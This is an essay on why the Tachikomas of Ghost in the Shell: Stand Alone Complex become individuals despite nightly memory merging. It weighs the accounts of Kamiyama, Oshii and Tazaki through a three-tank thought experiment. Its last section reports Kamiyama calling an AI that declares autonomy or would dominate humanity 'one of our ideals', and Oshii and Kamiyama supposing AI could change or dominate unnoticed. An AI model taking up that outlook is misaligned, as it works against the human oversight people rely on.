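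### Three tanks on a Tuesday morning

In the first season, Section 9 merges the Tachikomas' memories after each mission to keep them from becoming distinct, according to Tazaki's *This Is My Body* (2024), an essay for Kodansha's *Ghost in the Shell* site. To see why their individuality is a puzzle, suppose there are only three tanks, they leave the factory identical, and Section 9 merges their memories every night.

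On Monday, tank A looks for a dog with Miki, tank B guards a door and tank C reads a book. The tanks merge their memories overnight, so on Tuesday morning each one remembers all three Mondays. As the number of tanks grows, each tank gets a smaller share of its memories through its own body. Section 9 starts with nine Tachikomas, so after a year of nightly merging, each would remember nine years' worth of days but have lived only one year of them itself.

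A merged memory doesn't reliably show which Tachikoma it came from. The Tachikomas call themselves *boku*, a conventionally masculine Japanese word for "I." After three of them merge their memories, all three can say "I met Miki" with equal confidence, even though only one of them did.

The tanks can still differ after their memories are merged. Each stands in its own spot in the hangar, and its body has the same oil, dents and stiff joints as the day before. It may have a serial number or a standing assignment that the merging doesn't change. The day's events may also have changed how a tank thinks, and a process that copies only memories wouldn't pass that change to the others.

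Differences between the robots are easy to find but hard to preserve. Suppose C enjoys its book on Monday. By Tuesday, A and B remember enjoying it too, so all three should want another one. Anything that sets C apart either spreads to the others during the nightly merging or sits somewhere the merging doesn't reach.

The scene with Batou shows that some distinction between the tanks survives the merging of their memories. The tank can't tell from its memories whether it met Miki, but it knows that it is Batou's and infers that it must have met her. Tazaki writes that the merging makes it impossible for the tanks to distinguish who met the girl. That is true of their memories alone, but this tank can work out the answer from its connection to Batou. Still, the scene is only modest evidence of a personality, because a serial number and a duty roster would be enough for the right tank to identify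 itself, and a machine without a personality could have both.

### Batou's favorite

One explanation, from a caption in Fujimura's article, is that the Tachikomas were obedient at first, but one began to develop a sense of individuality after Batou showed it particular affection. Parallelization then spread the memory, and all of them gradually acquired distinct personalities. The caption doesn't attribute this account to Kamiyama.

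Suppose that Batou's favorite is tank A. After the tanks synchronize their memories, B and C remember his affection as clearly as A does. All three now have the idea that a tank can matter to somebody as an individual. This explains why the whole group worries about its future in episode 15, even though Batou has singled out only one of them.

The memory of being the favorite doesn't explain why the tanks differ from each other, because if all three share it, they are as alike as they were before. They differ once Batou comes into the hangar on Tuesday and picks tank A again, which confirms A's impression and disappoints the other two. That night they share those memories as well, so he has to choose A again on Wednesday to separate them. He also needs a way to find A. If merging has made the three minds the same, he can only go by A's body or by an identifier that belongs to it, such as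 a number.

The oil works differently because it stays in A overnight. If it has altered A's chip, A might draw different conclusions from the same memories, and the merging wouldn't undo that. But B and C never got any oil, so they would only receive memories of what A did under its influence.

The other Tachikomas also have personalities. One is logical and acts as the straight man to Batou's excitable tank, another has trouble keeping up with the discussions, and another is a bookworm. Batou's affection may have given them all the idea that they are individuals, but it doesn't explain why one became a reader and another became slow.

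### Sharing everything

In an interview with Production I.G, Kamiyama said he had chosen the title *Stand Alone Complex* as a warning. He thought that people who exchange only text messages fill the gaps with presumptions, and that relying too heavily on networks could lead to dangerous situations. But as he wrote the scripts, he realized that the Tachikomas were gaining individuality through sharing information, which he had never intended. He concluded that "true individuality would only stand out after parallelizing all of the information," and he took this as a hopeful sign for a networked society.

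On Monday evening, before the merging, someone asks the three tanks about death. A has a lot to say and B has nothing, but only because A spent the day with Miki. On Tuesday they all have the same information. If A now finds death sad and B finds it merely puzzling, the difference can't come from what they know, so it is more likely to reflect the tanks themselves.

Parallelization is therefore a good way to detect individuality, but it doesn't explain where individuality comes from. If merging left the Tachikomas exactly alike, no differences would stand out afterward. Kamiyama compares them to himself, because he tried to copy Oshii totally and never could. But he already differed from Oshii when he started, whereas the Tachikomas began as identical machines, so their first difference still has to be explained.

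The second season also suggests that full merging isn't necessary. The tanks have to share only essential data, and Kusanagi lets them keep their own personalities, which they do.

Kamiyama says he hadn't intended the theme, but he did plan part of the Tachikomas' story. In Tamashii Nations' *ROBOT SPIRITS Tachikoma series commercialization commemoration*, a 2020 interview tied to a line of toys, he said he had prepared their role in the final episode from the beginning and hidden its importance so that viewers would take them for pet robots. These statements can both be true if he knew how their story would end but discovered its theme along the way. That would fit what he told Asahara about the production: after enough thought, each character began to speak and move independently.

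### Having a body

In a March 2026 conversation that Fujimura wrote up, Oshii told Kamiyama that if every unit's memory is copied to all the others, the original should disappear and so should all the differences. Kamiyama replied that the Tachikomas had bodies, and that differences inevitably emerge once there is a physical form and persist even through parallelization.

This explains where the differences come from, which his earlier account did not. On Tuesday morning, A is facing the hangar door and B is facing the wall, so A sees Batou come in first. Their days already differ before anyone gives them an order. Batou can also find A again by its body, which stays separate from B's when their memories merge overnight.

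But a separate body doesn't guarantee a separate character. Two phones restored from the same backup are separate objects, and nobody expects them to develop different tastes. Something has to turn the tanks' different positions into different tastes, and the season's last episode suggests it is curiosity. If each tank pursues whatever catches its attention, where it happens to be standing can decide how it spends the day. Even then, by the next morning the others would remember that day too.

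A body may not be necessary either. Two copies of a program on two servers would also diverge if they talked to different people and didn't share their memories. Bodies matter more for the Tachikomas because Section 9 pools their histories, so the body is the most obvious thing each tank still has to itself. By the end of the second season, as Tazaki notes, the tanks' AI resides on servers aboard a satellite, so a Tachikoma's personality doesn't have to be inside its tank.

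A machine's body also affects how people treat it. Kamiyama told Tamashii Nations that people love the Tachikomas for their round, cute shape, whereas a machine that looks almost human can make them uneasy. This helps explain why Batou became attached to a Tachikoma, but not why he chose that particular one, since they all have the same shape.

It isn't clear when Kamiyama arrived at this explanation. In 2026 he said this was what he had imagined for the Tachikomas, and in 2020 he said that they expressed the question of whether a ghost and its body are inseparable. But when he discussed their individuality with Production I.G, soon after the first two seasons, he didn't mention their bodies. His remark elsewhere in that interview that "robots are robots only when they possess actual robotic bodies" was about how to revive the giant-robot genre. The explanation is therefore better evidence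 of how he now understands the Tachikomas than of what he had in mind in 2002.

### The tank that reads paper books

Tazaki, a professor at Rikkyo University who writes about gender, sexuality and the body, gives the body a larger role. He compares the Tachikomas to angels. Christian theologians typically hold that two dogs share the general form of a dog but are separate individuals because each is made of different matter. Angels have no matter, so medieval thinkers debated what could distinguish one angel from another. Angels also don't learn. An angel would know the hundred-millionth digit of pi without having to calculate it, as a human must.

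The merging makes the Tachikomas resemble angels, because they receive knowledge all at once and the differences between their bodies seem to stop mattering. But one of them begins to enjoy reading paper books through its optical sensors, even though it could download the text. Tazaki emphasizes that reading is learning, which happens over time and through a body, while a download skips that time.

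In the example, C is the reader. On Tuesday, A and B have everything C remembers. If those memories are complete, they include turning the pages, so A and B would seem to have spent the afternoon reading too. The explanation therefore works only if reading gave C something besides memories, most likely practice. If a pianist gave someone all her memories of playing, that person would still have clumsy fingers.

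If parallelization copies memories but not habits and skills, C wakes up on Tuesday as a slightly better and keener reader, while A and B only remember a book. C is then more likely to pick up the next one, and the gap grows. This explains a bookworm better than Batou's affection or simply having a body does, because it shows how a small difference could last overnight and build up. But it assumes a limit on the merging that neither Tazaki nor Kamiyama states explicitly.

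Tazaki also says that the Tachikomas don't feel the sense of being a unique individual. Their fear of being scrapped in episode 15 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Kusanagi is thinking of removing all of them, which would leave no tank at Section 9 to carry the shared memories. They could be afraid for the group. A better test would be whether a single tank objected to being scrapped after a merge, when the others already had all its memories.

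### Kamiyama and Oshii on real AI

The conversation in March 2026 was partly about present-day AI, which had disappointed Kamiyama. He had expected AI to assert its autonomy, perhaps even declare that it would dominate humanity. He told Oshii that this science-fiction future had in a sense been "one of our ideals." Instead, AI had become "a highly sophisticated search tool." He would have liked it to declare that it was a life form, as the Puppet Master does.

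Oshii agreed that AI at the time essentially recombined material that was already online, but he was more willing to believe it would go further. Researchers had told him a few years earlier that they wanted to create an intelligence with its own aesthetic sense, emotions and logic, rather than imitate human intelligence. He thought people might not notice such a change if they couldn't understand the machines' language. Kamiyama accepted this, and added that humans might not recognize it if AI came to dominate them. That weakens his case for waiting for a declaration, since an AI could change a great deal without making one that anybody understood.

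They also differed on how much a body matters. Kamiyama said that AI might evolve in an entirely different direction if it had one, and joked about putting it into Pepper, a humanoid robot. Oshii made the stronger claim that neither intelligence nor emotion can exist without a body, and said that a purely disembodied intelligence may be a science-fiction fantasy. The Tachikomas fit Kamiyama's view better, because their bodies help explain how they differ from one another but not why they can think. Oshii's view is hard to reconcile with his own bodiless Puppet Master, though he said he had deliberately left open whether it was alive.
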